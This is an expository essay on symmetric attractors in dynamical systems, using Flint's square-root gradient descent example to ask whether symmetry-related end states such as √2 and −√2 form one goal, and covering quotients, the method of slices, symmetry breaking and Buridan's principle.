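# Symmetry-Related Attractors and Whether Equivalent End States Form a Single Goal

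## A small example with two matching end states

In dynamical systems theory, an attractor is a set of states that a system approaches from all nearby starting points and then stays in. A marble in a bowl has one attractor, the resting position at the bottom. Many systems have several, and when the laws of a system are symmetrical, the attractors often match. A ball can come to rest in either of two equally deep valleys, a magnet can end up pointing up or down, and a neural network can compute the same function with its neurons in many different orders. Some researchers define optimization in terms of attractors, because a system that keeps returning to the same end state after disturbances looks like a system with a goal. When end states match, it is unclear how many goals the system has. The two valleys could count as two goals, of which the ball reaches one, or as a single goal that the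 ball can reach in two ways. The choice affects how robust the system seems and what we expect it to do after a disturbance.

The difficulty already appears in an eight-line computer program that calculates the square root of two.

### Flint's program

Alex Flint uses this program as the opening example of *The ground of optimization* (2020), an essay that defines optimization by the way a whole physical system tends to develop. The program looks for the value of x that makes the objective (x² − 2)² as small as possible. The objective is never negative and equals zero when x² = 2, so finding a minimum means finding a square root of two. The method is gradient descent: the program holds a current estimate, computes the slope of the objective there, which is 4x(x² − 2), and moves the estimate a little way downhill. With a step size η the update is

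x → x − 4ηx(x² − 2).

Flint starts the estimate at 1.0, sets η to 0.001 and lets the loop stop once the slope is smaller than 10⁻⁸.

Suppose a programmer halts the loop with a debugger, overwrites the estimate with another number and lets the loop continue. Most programs would crash or return a wrong answer. This one takes its next step from the new number and works its way back to a correct answer. Such an interference is a perturbation, and Flint considers the program an optimizing system because it can absorb perturbations.

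Flint describes the program using two sets of states. The basin of attraction contains every starting state from which the system ends in a given attractor. For this program, he takes it to be every floating-point number the computer can represent. The target configuration set is the small set of states that the system tends towards despite perturbations. Here he includes only the configuration in which the estimate equals √2. Flint writes that, given time to converge fully, the program will output "the exact same answer it would have output without the perturbation".

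### The other minimum

The number −√2 also squares to two, so the objective has a second minimum, exactly as deep as the one at √2. Replacing x with −x in the update changes only the sign of the result. With η = 0.01, the program can therefore produce the sequence 1, 1.04, 1.078 and so on up to √2, or the sequence −1, −1.04, −1.078 and so on down to −√2. A symmetry of the dynamics is a transformation of the states that turns every possible history of a system into another possible history, and swapping x for −x is one. Attractors or states are copies if a symmetry maps them onto each other, so the two square roots are copies.

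One might guess that positive starts lead to √2 and negative starts to −√2. That holds for a ball creeping downhill through syrup. A program moves in jumps, though, and its jumps can carry it across. With η = 0.01, ten times the step in the original code, the arithmetic is easy to follow:

| Starting estimate | After one step | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | √2 |
| −1 | −1.04 | −√2 |
| 0 | 0 | stays at 0 |
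| 6 | −2.16 | −√2 |
| 7 | −6.16 | √2 |
| 7.3 | −7.68 | grows without limit |

The estimate at 0 does not move because the slope is zero there, at the top of the hump between the minima. Zero is still not an attractor, because an estimate slightly to one side moves away, with its distance from 0 growing by about 8 percent per step at first. At 6 the slope is so steep that one step carries the estimate past both minima, though the objective still falls from 1156 to about 7.

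Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, works out this system exactly in a rescaled form with minima at 1 and −1. "The two basins are not separated by sign," he notes. Translated to the objective (x² − 2)², his formulas put the first change of sign at x² = 2 + 1/(4η) and the outer limit of convergence at x² = 2 + 1/(2η). For η = 0.01 these are x ≈ 5.20 and x ≈ 7.21. Between them the two basins alternate in ever narrower bands. Starts from 5.20 to about 6.79 end at −√2, those in the next band end at √2, and so on up to 7.21. (A start exactly on a border between bands eventually lands on 0 and stays there.)

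The smaller step size in Flint's own code extends the range of convergence to about 22.4, but the range is still finite. From a first guess of 23, the estimates grow without bound, so his remark that the initial estimate can be any number whatsoever is too broad. Shrinking the stated basin easily fixes this error. The second minimum is harder to handle because one can either cut the basin down to the starting points that reach √2 or enlarge the target to include −√2.

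A single attractor can contain two states, which is different from having two attractors. At η = 0.15, by Hofmann's formulas, a typical positive or negative start within range no longer settles at a minimum. On the positive side, the estimate ends up alternating between about 1.03 and 1.61. These two values form one attractor, since the system keeps visiting both, and their mirror images form another. At small steps, √2 and −√2 are separate attractors of one state each, and an undisturbed run reaches only one of them. At η just under 0.2, where the motion has become chaotic, the estimate starts to cross between the positive and negative sides, and the two ranges merge. The number of attractors depends on the dynamics and cannot be determined from the objective (x² − 2)² alone, which is the same in all these cases.

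### Room for several targets

The general definition in *The ground of optimization* is broader than the square-root example. An optimizing system has "a tendency to evolve towards one of a set of configurations" from anywhere in a larger basin, and it keeps that tendency, with respect to the same set, despite perturbations. Flint says the set may have many members. For example, if a ball is in a valley with multiple local minima, a perturbation "may cause it to evolve towards a different member of this set". Similarly, cutting branches off a growing tree will probably change its final shape, but the tree still grows towards one of the configurations in which it has reached full size. There are very many such configurations, with different forks and leaf positions, and Flint counts them all as targets of one optimizing system.

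By that standard, the program should have two targets. The essay does not draw this conclusion, and its later discussion of gradient descent assumes a globally convex objective, which (x² − 2)² is not.

Even the "single" target is a set of configurations. Flint insists that the system's configurations are physical arrangements of the atoms in the computer, and an enormous number of these arrangements store the same estimate in memory. He groups them together without argument, and nobody is likely to object, because the differences between them don't affect the calculation. The dispute is therefore over which differences one may ignore, and whether the sign of the estimate is one of them.

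The definition gives only loose guidance on that. It requires the target set to be small compared with the basin, but it has no rule for which end states belong together. The essay's own negative example shows the gap. Billiard balls bouncing around a table will come to rest, and if someone moves a ball while they are rolling, they will come to rest in a different arrangement. Flint concludes that the table is not an optimizing system. Yet a ball among several valleys also comes to rest somewhere else after a large enough push, and he accepts that case. One could try to rescue the billiard table by declaring "all balls at rest" to be the target set. What separates the cases seems to be size: the balls can stop almost anywhere on the table, whereas the ball in the valleys can stop at only a few points. But the size of a set depends on what one compares it with. If a configuration includes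 the speeds of the balls as well as their positions, the resting arrangements are a thin slice of the whole. (Measures of optimization in bits attach a number to this kind of smallness.)

### Three candidate answers

There are at least three ways to say what the goal of the square-root program is.

The goal might be the state that the program reaches, which is √2 when it starts at 1 and −√2 when it starts at −1. This fits ordinary usage. Python's square root function prints 1.41421356237, and a user who got the negative number would report a bug. But if we name the goal only after the run is over, no run can miss it. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, notes that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system and lists "trivial optimization targets" among the difficult cases, since one could claim that any system was optimizing for its exact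 outcome. The answer does imply a testable prediction if the goal is tied to a basin. If the goal is √2 once the estimate stands at 1.3, the estimate should return to √2 after being overwritten with 0.2 or 5, and it does.

The goal might instead be the set containing both √2 and −√2. This fits the general definition and the example of the ball among several minima, but it lacks a rule for which attractors can be grouped. If any two attractors can share a target set, then a system with two unrelated end states also has one goal, and the number of goals depends only on how we choose to group the end states.

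The goal might instead be a property that both states have, that of squaring to two. Unlike a bare list, a property gives a reason for grouping the states. The dynamics also offers some support for this view. Hofmann follows x² instead of x, and the next value of x² depends only on the present one, so one can calculate its whole course without knowing the sign of x. Such a reduced description, in which all copies count as one point, is called a quotient. However, many properties pick out the same two states on the number line. They are also the real solutions of x⁴ = 4, the numbers at distance √2 from zero, and the minima of the objective. The behavior of this one program gives no reason to prefer any of these descriptions.

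### After a push

The choice matters most when predicting what the system will do after a disturbance. The program has no memory of earlier estimates, so a push amounts to a fresh start from wherever it leaves the estimate. If the program settles at √2, with η = 0.01, and we overwrite the estimate with −0.3, the estimate goes to −√2. Anyone who took √2 to be the goal, and every number to be in its basin, would have expected it to return to √2. Taking the goal to be the pair, or the property, leads to the correct prediction that the estimate will end at a square root of two, but not to a prediction of which one. The broader goal therefore gives a prediction that holds after more pushes but is less specific about each. Predicting which root the estimate will reach also requires the separate basins.

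How robust we judge the same eight lines of code to be also depends on the goal. If the goal is √2, the program tolerates any overwrite between 0 and 5.20, plus some scattered bands further out, but it fails if the value is overwritten with −0.3. If the goal is either root, the program tolerates any overwrite between −7.21 and 7.21 except 0 and the border points that lead to 0.

Retargetability, another measure in Flint's essay, depends even more sharply on the choice. He calls a system retargetable if a microscopic perturbation can turn it into an optimizing system with a different target configuration set, and he says that a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley generally lacks this feature. But if a ball starts almost exactly on the ridge between two valleys, a microscopic push decides where it will end up. If each valley is a separate goal, the push changes the goal, and the ball is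 retargetable at least in this position. If the valleys form one target set, the push changes which member the ball reaches but not the goal.

Research on neural network training already distinguishes the two levels. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, study the task of writing a number y as a product, with the loss ½(uv − y)² in the simplest case. (If u and v both equal x and y is two, this is half the square-root objective.) They define a basin of attraction for each stationary point and, separately, a "convergence region", which is the union of the basins of all the global minimizers. They prove that, for step sizes below a certain bound, this region is a smooth, bounded domain apart from a negligible set of points. The individual basins are intricately mixed along its edge. Arbitrarily close to any edge point, there are starts that lead to minimizers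 of every possible norm and others that lead to a saddle point at zero. Just inside the edge, a run is therefore practically certain to reach some minimizer, but changing the last decimal place of the start can change which one. The minimizers differ in norm and are not all copies of each other, so the result is not limited to end states related by symmetry. The narrowing bands below 7.21 are a milder example of the same behavior.

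The pair √2 and −√2 and the property "squares to two" lead to the same predictions as long as the state is a single number. If the state has a second coordinate y and the objective is (x² + y² − 2)², the minima form a whole circle that includes the original two points. A push in the y direction will then usually leave the system at a minimum other than those two. "Squares to two" covers the entire circle if it refers to distance from the center, but only the original two points if it refers to x alone. The original program doesn't determine which reading to carry over.

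## How symmetry makes a family of attractors, and how to treat it as one

The square-root program has two matching end states because its update rule treats positive and negative numbers alike. For any system with a symmetric law, the same reasoning gives the number of matching attractors and a reduced description in which they become a single attractor.

### Symmetric laws

Write f for the rule that takes the present state x to the next one, and g for a transformation of the states, such as changing a sign or rotating by a quarter turn. The transformation is a symmetry of the dynamics if

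f(gx) = g f(x)

for every state x. In other words, transforming the state and then letting the system take a step gives the same result as taking the step and then transforming. Mathematicians call such a rule equivariant. For the change of sign in the square-root program, the condition reads f(−x) = −f(x). In continuous time, where a law x' = v(x) gives the velocity at each state, the condition for a linear g is v(gx) = g v(x).

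The objective (x² − 2)² has the same value at x and −x. ChaosBook's *Flips, slides and turns*, a chapter of an online textbook on chaos by the physicist Predrag Cvitanović and co-authors, calls such a function invariant, to distinguish it from an equivariant rule. An invariant objective guarantees equivariant gradient descent only if the transformation preserves distances, as a change of sign does. Doubling u and halving v, for example, doesn't change the loss that Liang and Montúfar studied, ½(uv − y)², but it doesn't preserve distances. With y = 2 and step size η, a gradient step from (1, 1) leads to (1 + η, 1 + η), which the transformation takes to (2 + 2η, 0.5 + 0.5η). A step from the transformed starting point, (2, 0.5), leads instead to (2 + 0.5η, 0.5 + 2η). The transformation is therefore a symmetry of the loss but not of the dynamics, so it doesn't make the equally good minima it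 connects copies of one another.

Suppose that A is an attractor with basin B, and that g is a symmetry of the dynamics, so f(gx) = g f(x). Applying this rule twice gives f(f(gx)) = f(g f(x)) = g f(f(x)), and the same holds for any number of steps, so the run from gx is the g-image of the run from x. If x lies in B, its run approaches A, so the run from gx approaches gA, the image of A. Applying the same argument to the inverse of g shows that any point whose run approaches gA lies in gB, so the basin of gA is exactly gB. Since g maps the points near A to the points near gA, all starts near gA approach it, which makes gA an attractor too.

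The copies are also equally stable. Differentiating the symmetry condition gives Df(gx) = g Df(x) g⁻¹, where Df is the matrix that describes how small errors grow or shrink in one step. The matrices at x and gx therefore have the same eigenvalues. In the program, a small error at either root is multiplied by 1 − 16η each step, which is 0.84 when η is 0.01. The basins are mirror images too, so the band of positive starts that end at −√2 has a matching band, from −6.79 to −5.20, whose starts end at √2.

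Melbourne, Dellnitz and Golubitsky (1993) prove in *The Structure of Symmetric Attractors* that an attractor A and its image gA either coincide or have no point in common. This rules out partial overlap, which would make them hard to count. Their proof supposes that the two sets share a point. A run that keeps tracing out gA must then at some time come very close to A, and stability keeps it close to A forever. All of gA therefore lies in A, and the same argument with the sets swapped shows that A lies in gA.

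Melbourne and colleagues require that an attractor be approached from all nearby starting points and that a single run keep returning, arbitrarily closely, to every state in it. The pair {√2, −√2} would qualify as one attractor under the first condition alone. But no run of the program at small step sizes keeps returning to both roots, so the pair is two attractors.

### Counting the copies

All the symmetries of a system form its symmetry group G. Applying one symmetry after another, or undoing one, also gives a member of G. The orbit of an attractor A is the set of all copies of A that G produces, and the stabilizer of A is the set of symmetries in G that map A to itself.

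The size of the stabilizer determines the number of copies. Two symmetries g and h send A to the same copy exactly when doing h and then undoing g leaves A in place, that is, when g⁻¹h belongs to the stabilizer. For each copy there are therefore as many symmetries leading to it as the stabilizer has members. The group splits into equal batches, one for each copy, so

number of copies = |G| / |stabilizer|,

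where the bars mean the number of members. ChaosBook's *world in a mirror* (2011) calls this number the multiplicity of a solution. The square-root program has two symmetries, changing the sign and doing nothing. Only doing nothing leaves √2 in place, so √2 belongs to a family of 2/1 = 2. Both leave 0 in place, so 0 has no copy besides itself.

In a less trivial case, the program runs on two numbers at once, with the objective (x² − 2)² + (y² − 2)². The minima are the corners of a square, (±√2, ±√2). Changing the sign of x, changing the sign of y, swapping x with y, and combining these operations give eight symmetries: the square's four rotations, including the rotation by zero, and its four reflections. The stabilizer of the corner (√2, √2) has two members, doing nothing and swapping the coordinates, so the symmetries take that corner to 8/2 = 4 points, which are all the corners.

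| State | Size of stabilizer | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| (√2, √2), a minimum | 2 | 4 |
| (√2, 0), a saddle between two minima | 2 | 4 |
| (0, 0), the top of the hump | 8 | 1 |
| (1, 0.5), an ordinary starting point | 1 | 8 |

There are as many minima as saddles, but no symmetry maps a minimum to a saddle. The formula counts the members of only one family, and a system can have several.

The Lorenz system, a drastically simplified model of convection in a fluid heated from below, has a symmetry in three dimensions. Its equations are

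x' = σ(y − x), y' = x(ρ − z) − y, z' = xy − βz.

In the Lorenz system, a half-turn about the z-axis, which changes the signs of x and y and leaves z unchanged, turns solutions into solutions. With the common choice σ = 10 and β = 8/3, and a moderate heating parameter of ρ = 10, the system has two stable fixed points, near (4.90, 4.90, 9) and (−4.90, −4.90, 9). They represent steady fluid rolls turning in opposite directions. The symmetry group consists of the identity and the half-turn, and only the identity leaves a given roll in place, so there are two copies. The half-turn leaves every point of the z-axis in place, including the origin, so the origin has no other copy. As ChaosBook points out, a state that starts on the axis never leaves it. It sinks towards the origin, where the fluid is still.

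### Attractors that are symmetric only as a whole

At ρ = 28, both steady rolls are unstable. A typical run settles on a butterfly-shaped attractor, where it circles one of the formerly stable fixed points and then the other, switching at irregular intervals. The half-turn maps this attractor onto itself, although it moves almost every point in it. The attractor's stabilizer is therefore the whole group, and the formula gives 2/2 = 1 copy. There is no need to decide whether to group the two sides related by the half-turn, because a single run visits both.

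Melbourne and colleagues therefore distinguish the symmetries that fix every point of an attractor from those that only preserve it as a set. Averaging over time often reveals the difference. In the Lorenz system at ρ = 10, the long-run average of x is 4.90 or −4.90, depending on the start. At ρ = 28 it is zero, even though x is hardly ever zero. Melbourne and colleagues expect the same in many chaotic systems, but say that this is difficult to prove rigorously for any given system of partial differential equations. They cite experiments by Gollub and co-workers on a layer of fluid shaken up and down. When the shaking is strong, the surface looks irregular at every instant, but the light passing through it, averaged over time, can show a regular pattern that fits the symmetry of the apparatus.

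Attractors can have only certain kinds of symmetry. In the plane, for example, a continuous rule with the symmetry of a hexagon can have an attractor with the full hexagonal symmetry, but never one with exactly the symmetry of an equilateral triangle. An attractor with exactly triangular symmetry would have a stabilizer of six members in a group of twelve, so there would be two copies of it.

The mirror lines are the obstacle. A hexagon has six, and a triangular attractor would be symmetric about only three of them. It could not touch the other three, because a point on a mirror line is its own reflection, so the attractor would share that point with its mirror image and would have to coincide with it. Those three lines cut the plane into six wedges, and the attractor must lie in pieces inside them. Melbourne and colleagues show that the dynamics moves a finite number of such pieces around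 in a fixed cycle. A symmetry commutes with the dynamics, so it can only shift the pieces along the cycle, and two shifts give the same result in either order. But applying a rotation and a reflection of a triangle in the two possible orders gives results that differ by a rotation through a third of a turn. This third of a turn would have to leave every piece where it is, yet it carries each piece into a different wedge.

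The general theorem has the same two ingredients. An attractor's symmetry group must contain a normal subgroup (one that stays the same however the larger group rearranges it) that fixes a region between the forbidden mirrors, and the quotient by that subgroup must be cyclic, meaning that it contains only the repeats of a single operation. *A Note on Symmetries of Invariant Sets with Compact Group Actions* (1993) reports that Ashwin and Melbourne later constructed examples to prove that these conditions are sufficient as well as necessary. Cyclic symmetry groups are always allowed, so a hexagonal rule can have an attractor shaped like a three-bladed propeller, with the rotations of a triangle but none of its reflections. For smooth reversible rules and for flows, Field, Melbourne and Nicol (1996), in *Symmetric Attractors for Diffeomorphisms and Flows*, find no restriction if the group has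 no reflections and the dimension is high enough.

These theorems limit what a single run can cover, but they don't restrict which separate attractors an observer may group into one target configuration set.

### Folding the copies together

To treat copies as one, we can group each state with all its copies into an orbit and describe the system in terms of orbits. If y = gx is a copy of x, then f(y) = g f(x) is a copy of f(x), so all the copies of a state move to copies of a single next state. The reduced system, called the quotient, therefore has its own rule for moving from one orbit to the next.

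For the square-root problem in continuous time, the law is x' = −4x(x² − 2). A state x and its copy −x have the same square, so u = x² can serve as the coordinate of the quotient. By the chain rule,

u' = 2x x' = −8x²(x² − 2) = −8u(u − 2).

The new law does not depend on the sign of x, and it has rest points at u = 0 and u = 2. Between them u rises, and above 2 it falls, so u = 2 is the only attractor and every positive start leads to it. The solution starting from u₀ is u(t) = 2/(1 + (2/u₀ − 1)e^(−16t)). For example, u is about 1.66 at t = 0.1 whether x starts at 1 or −1.

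The quotient contains everything that is the same for all copies, which here includes the value of the objective, (u − 2)², and the rate at which small errors die out. It leaves out only the label, which identifies the copy the system reached. In the continuous flow, the label is the sign of x, which never changes because x never crosses zero. That sign and u(t) together determine x(t).

The program moves in discrete steps, so x can change sign. Each step multiplies x by 1 − 4η(u − 2), and the sign flips when this factor is negative. The factor depends only on u, so the quotient determines when the sign flips, and one can compute the course of u first and then add the signs.

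Leaving out the label can turn an oscillation into a fixed point. At η = 0.01, an estimate placed exactly at the outer limit of convergence, √52 ≈ 7.21, jumps to −7.21 and back, and would do so forever in exact arithmetic. In the quotient, u stays at 52.

One can also treat symmetric states as one by keeping a single representative of each orbit, which doesn't require finding a coordinate such as x². For example, one can keep the half-line x ≥ 0 and reflect the state back whenever it leaves. ChaosBook calls such a region a fundamental domain. For the square, it is a wedge covering an eighth of the plane. For the Lorenz system, it is half of the space, bounded by a plane through the z-axis. The two steady rolls become one point in the quotient, and the two-eared butterfly becomes a "single-eared" flow that ChaosBook (2008) names after Van Gogh.

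### Continuous symmetries and the method of slices

Some symmetries form a continuous range. A pattern of eddies in a long uniform pipe can be shifted slightly along the pipe or rotated slightly about its axis, and the same physics applies. The orbit of a state is then a continuous curve or surface. For example, the objective (x² + y² − 2)² has a circle of minima. Setting u = x² + y² again gives the quotient flow u' = −8u(u − 2), but the label is now an angle.

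Invariant quantities such as x² + y² are hard to find for a simulated fluid with thousands of coordinates. *Periodic orbit analysis of a system with continuous symmetry* (Budanur, Borrero-Echeverry and Cvitanović, 2015) reports that finding them by computer algebra becomes impractical beyond about a dozen dimensions, even when the only symmetry is a single rotation. Turbulence researchers therefore often use the method of slices, which picks one representative from each orbit. Cvitanović and his collaborators developed the method for turbulent flows, but the idea goes back to the geometer Élie Cartan, and *Continuous symmetry reduction and return maps for high-dimensional flows* (2010) calls it "frequently reinvented".

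Froehlich and Cvitanović (2011), in *Reduction of continuous symmetries of chaotic flows by the method of slices*, start from a fixed reference pattern, the template. They shift or rotate each new state of the fluid until it matches the template as closely as possible. The shifted state represents the whole orbit, and the amount of shift, θ, is the label. At the closest match, a further small shift brings no improvement, so the representative lies in a flat slice through the space of states, at right angles to the direction t₀ in which the symmetry moves the template. In the example with the circle, the template can be the point (1, 0). A small rotation moves it in the y direction, so the slice is the positive half of the x-axis, and θ is the angle of the original point.

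The method also splits the law of motion into two parts. If v is the velocity at the representative state and t is the direction in which the symmetry moves that state, the reduced velocity is v − θ't. The shift changes at the rate

θ' = ⟨v, t₀⟩ / ⟨t, t₀⟩,

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. Both parts depend only on the representative, so, as with the sign in the square-root program, the label follows the motion without influencing it. Budanur and colleagues call the formula for θ' the reconstruction equation, because it allows one to recover the full history of the fluid from the reduced one.

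The formula fails where ⟨t, t₀⟩ is zero. In the example, this happens at the center of the circle, where the angle is undefined. In a turbulent flow, a state very unlike the template can have two almost equally good matches, and the reduced description then jumps from one to the other while the fluid changes smoothly. Froehlich and Cvitanović recommend covering the space with several slices, each around a different common pattern. For flows that repeat along one direction, Budanur and colleagues describe a simpler remedy, which is to shift each state so that its longest wave always has the same phase. This works as long as that wave does not vanish.

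Symmetry reduction makes repetition easier to find. A pattern that returns further down the pipe doesn't look like a repeat until one removes the shift. According to *Cartography of high-dimensional flows* (2012), symmetry reduction of simulated pipe flow led to the discovery of the first such shifted repeats embedded in turbulence. In *Estimating the Reynolds number dependence of the chaotic attractor dimension*, Cleary and Page (2025) applied symmetry reduction to a two-dimensional flow with a continuous shift and 16 discrete copies of each state. They moved every snapshot to one of the 16 corresponding regions and fixed its shift, then trained neural networks to compress the data. Using these networks, they estimated that the attractor's dimension grows roughly as the cube root of the Reynolds number, which measures the strength of inertia relative to viscosity.

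Researchers disagree about whether this step is necessary. *Cartography of high-dimensional flows* states that one must remove a continuous symmetry before any detailed analysis. *Dynamics of a Data-Driven Low-Dimensional Model of Turbulent Minimal Pipe Flow* (2024) skips it because removing the shift along the pipe lowers the dimension by only one. *Uncovering Extreme Event Mechanisms for Prediction and Control with Sensitivity-Balanced Projections* (2026) uses the reduction as an optional check, which merged two flow patterns that differed only by a shift. For these researchers, whether to count copies as one depends on what they want to learn about the flow.

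### A quotient is always available

The general argument relies only on the symmetry of the dynamics, so every system with a symmetry has a quotient, whether or not anyone would credit it with a goal. The fact that x² follows a law of its own is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that the program's goal is the property "squares to two".

The symmetry also does not determine how many attractors to treat as one, since we can form a quotient by any subgroup as well as by the whole group. For the objective (x² − 2)² + (y² − 2)², there are four attractors if we ignore no symmetries, two if we ignore only the sign of x, and one if we ignore all eight symmetries. All three descriptions follow exact laws, and the dynamics does not determine which is the right level for counting goals.

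Two flows can have the same quotient, with a single attractor, and still behave very differently. If we add a steady rotation to the flow on (x² + y² − 2)², the state circles the center at a constant rate while it approaches the circle of minima. The equation for u does not change, but the state now passes through every point of the circle again and again instead of coming to rest at one. This behavior is more typical. Melbourne and Stewart (1997), in *Symmetric ω-limit sets for smooth Γ-equivariant dynamical systems with Γ0 abelian*, show that, under fairly mild assumptions and when the continuous symmetries commute with each other, the set a run settles on usually has all of those symmetries. Gradient descent is an exception because it never moves in a direction that leaves the objective unchanged.

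Flint denies that a billiard table is an optimizing system, yet treating its symmetric end states as one can leave it with a single attractor. Imagine one ball on an endless, uniform table with friction, so that its position q and velocity v obey q' = v and v' = −cv. Shifting everything by any distance is a symmetry, and these shifts make all resting places equivalent. The quotient by these shifts is v' = −cv, which has a single attractor at v = 0, and the ball reaches it after any push. If a quotient with one attractor were enough for a goal, the ball would have the goal of being at rest. Anyone who agrees with Flint about the table therefore needs a further reason to ignore the sign of a square root but not the resting place of a ball.

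## How one of the matching states is picked

After a push, the ball on the endless table comes to rest somewhere new, and nothing pulls it back. The square-root problem behaves the same way in one direction as soon as the state has a second coordinate. Rotating the objective about its center gives

V = (x² + y² − 2)²,

which physicists call the Mexican-hat potential. It has a hump of height 4 in the middle and, around it, a circular valley of radius √2 where V is zero everywhere. The system must end up at one point of this valley, and the symmetry gives no reason for it to be one point rather than another.

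### Stiff and flat directions

The stiffness of a minimum in a given direction is the second derivative of V in that direction. It measures how strongly the slope drives the state back after a small displacement. For the Mexican hat, the second derivative is 12x² + 4y² − 8 in the x direction and 4x² + 12y² − 8 in the y direction. At the minimum (√2, 0), the x direction runs across the valley and has stiffness 24 − 8 = 16, while the y direction runs along the valley and has stiffness 8 − 8 = 0. In continuous time, gradient descent shrinks a small error across the valley by the factor e^(−16t) but never corrects an error along the valley.

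A continuous symmetry that moves a minimum always produces a flat direction of this kind, because a slight rotation takes the minimum to a neighboring point at the same height. The original objective (x² − 2)² has no flat direction because its only symmetry swaps √2 and −√2, which are separated by a hump.

In field theory, the flat direction gives rise to waves called Goldstone modes. Let every point along a line have its own pair (x, y), and let the energy per unit length be V plus half the squared rate at which the pair changes along the line. Rotating all the pairs by the same angle takes no energy. Winding them through one full turn over a length L requires energy 4π²/L, which falls towards zero as L grows, so long ripples along the valley need almost no energy. Yoichiro Nambu found these modes in the theory of superconductors, and Jeffrey Goldstone then worked out the general argument.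 Examples include sound waves in a crystal and waves of tilting magnetization in a magnet. In particle physics, the modes appear as massless particles. Gauge symmetries, which relate different descriptions of one physical state, are an exception. Ripples across the valley are subject to the stiffness of 16 at any wavelength, and they correspond to particles with mass.

### Which pushes the system undoes

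*The ground of optimization* measures a system's robustness by how many dimensions we can push it along, and how far, without changing its tendency towards the target configuration set. On the Mexican hat, gradient descent moves the state straight towards or away from the center, so the angle never changes. A state at (√2, 0) therefore returns after we push it outward to (1.8, 0), but after a push along the valley to (√2, 0.3), it settles near (1.38, 0.29), about 12 degrees around the circle.

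If the target is the single point (√2, 0), the system therefore fails the test even for the tiniest push along the valley. An arc of the circle fails too, because a small push near its end can carry the state past the end for good. If the target is the whole circle, the system passes for every push except one that lands exactly on the center. (The circle is still not a single attractor in the sense of Melbourne and colleagues, since each undisturbed run stops at one point.)

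With two separate wells, the system returns to √2 after a small push but can end at −√2 after a large one, as in the debugger example. The target {√2} therefore meets Flint's definition only if all pushes are small, while {√2, −√2} also meets it for larger ones. The definition doesn't set the size of the pushes, so it allows either target. Counting the system's goals requires knowing what pushes it will face, and random noise can occasionally add up to a large one over a long enough time.

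The test still doesn't explain why we should treat the endless table differently from the square root. If anything, it gives us more reason to group the ball's resting places, because the slightest shift is permanent and grouping is therefore required, whereas grouping the two roots is optional. The remaining difference between the Mexican hat and the table is the extent of the target. The circle is only 2π√2 ≈ 8.9 units long in an unbounded plane, while the ball can rest anywhere on the table.

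### Spontaneous and explicit symmetry breaking

In spontaneous symmetry breaking, a system with symmetric laws settles into a state that lacks the full symmetry. The laws treat √2 and −√2 alike, yet each run ends at only one of them. In explicit symmetry breaking, a term in the laws or the surroundings favors one copy. We can add such a term to the square-root problem by tilting the landscape:

V = (x² − 2)² − hx.

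With h = 0.1, the positive minimum is about 0.28 lower than the negative one, and the top of the hump moves from 0 to about −0.0125. A system that starts at 0 now settles at the positive minimum. One that starts at −1 still settles at the negative minimum, which remains an attractor until h exceeds about 4.35. A slight tilt therefore changes the outcome only for systems that start near the top of the hump.

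The Mexican hat is much more sensitive. If we subtract hx from its potential, with any positive h, only one attractor remains, where the valley crosses the positive x-axis. Every start leads there except those exactly on the negative x-axis, which can stop at a saddle. Motion along the valley is slow because the stiffness in that direction is only about h/√2, which is 0.007 for h = 0.01, compared with 16 across the valley. The end points of a short experiment would therefore seem to form a circle, but they would gather at a single point if it ran long enough.

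Curie's principle is that the symmetries of causes reappear in their effects. Spontaneous symmetry breaking only appears to violate it. A deterministic run whose laws and starting point are fully symmetric stays symmetric, so an estimate at exactly 0 remains at 0. If a run ends at √2, some asymmetry must have come from its starting point or from a disturbance along the way. Flint's program ends at the positive root because the first line of its code always sets the starting estimate to 1.0.

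Although each run loses the symmetry, the distribution of outcomes over many runs keeps it. If x and −x are equally likely starting points, about half of all runs reach each root. On the Mexican hat, runs that start evenly spread around the center end evenly spread around the circle. Random disturbances don't change this as long as they have no preferred direction.

The principle can also be used as a test. If far more than half of a large number of runs end at √2, then the starts, the disturbances or the laws must favor the positive side. *Directed transport of Brownian particles in a double symmetric potential* applies the same reasoning to microscopic particles in a repeating landscape. Their random motion can turn into a steady drift only if something breaks the left-right symmetry and the system is out of thermal equilibrium. In the paper's model, particles switch between two copies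 of a symmetric landscape, one shifted relative to the other, and the unequal switching rates create the asymmetry.

### Undecided starts

Starts near the top of the hump reach a root eventually, but they can take a long time. Close to 0, the law x' = −4x(x² − 2) is nearly x' = 8x, so an initial offset ε grows as εe^(8t), and the time to leave is about ln(1/ε)/8. The exact solution for x² gives these times:

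| Initial offset ε | Time until x reaches 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 0.001 | 0.91 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.77 |
| 10⁻¹² | 3.50 |

Making the offset a thousand times smaller adds only 0.86 to the time, or about 90 program steps at η = 0.01. But the time has no upper limit, because one can always choose a smaller offset.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2012) argues in *Buridan's Principle* that no continuous mechanism can be certain to turn a continuously varying input into a discrete decision within a fixed time. He starts from an old puzzle about an ass that stands midway between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. Suppose the bales are at 0 and 1, and let Aₜ(x) be the position at time t of an ass that started at x. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so Aₜ(0) = 0 and Aₜ(1) = 1. If the later position depends continuously on the starting position,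 Aₜ must also take every value in between. So for any time t, however late, there is a range of starting positions from which the ass has reached neither bale.

The argument doesn't depend on how the ass decides. Adding a rule to go left when undecided doesn't avoid the problem, because the ass then faces the same problem in deciding whether it is undecided. The square-root program also meets the condition, at least in exact arithmetic, because each step is a polynomial in x, so the estimate after any number of steps depends continuously on the starting value.

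A choice from a continuous range doesn't help either. Lamport considers an airplane that is heading for a balloon and can pass it on any side, including above or below. If the plane cannot stop, and always passes on the side where it started when it starts far enough out, some starting positions must still lead to a collision. Similarly, the state in the Mexican hat can leave the hump in any direction, but for any given time there must be a starting point from which it is still on the hump.

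People often suggest that noise would break the tie, since nobody can balance a ball on a knife edge. Lamport replies that noise makes it impossible to starve the ass on purpose, but it could still starve by accident, because a random vibration is as likely to hold up a falling ball as to topple a balanced one. He finds it less clear whether continuity holds in quantum physics, and gives no general proof for that case.

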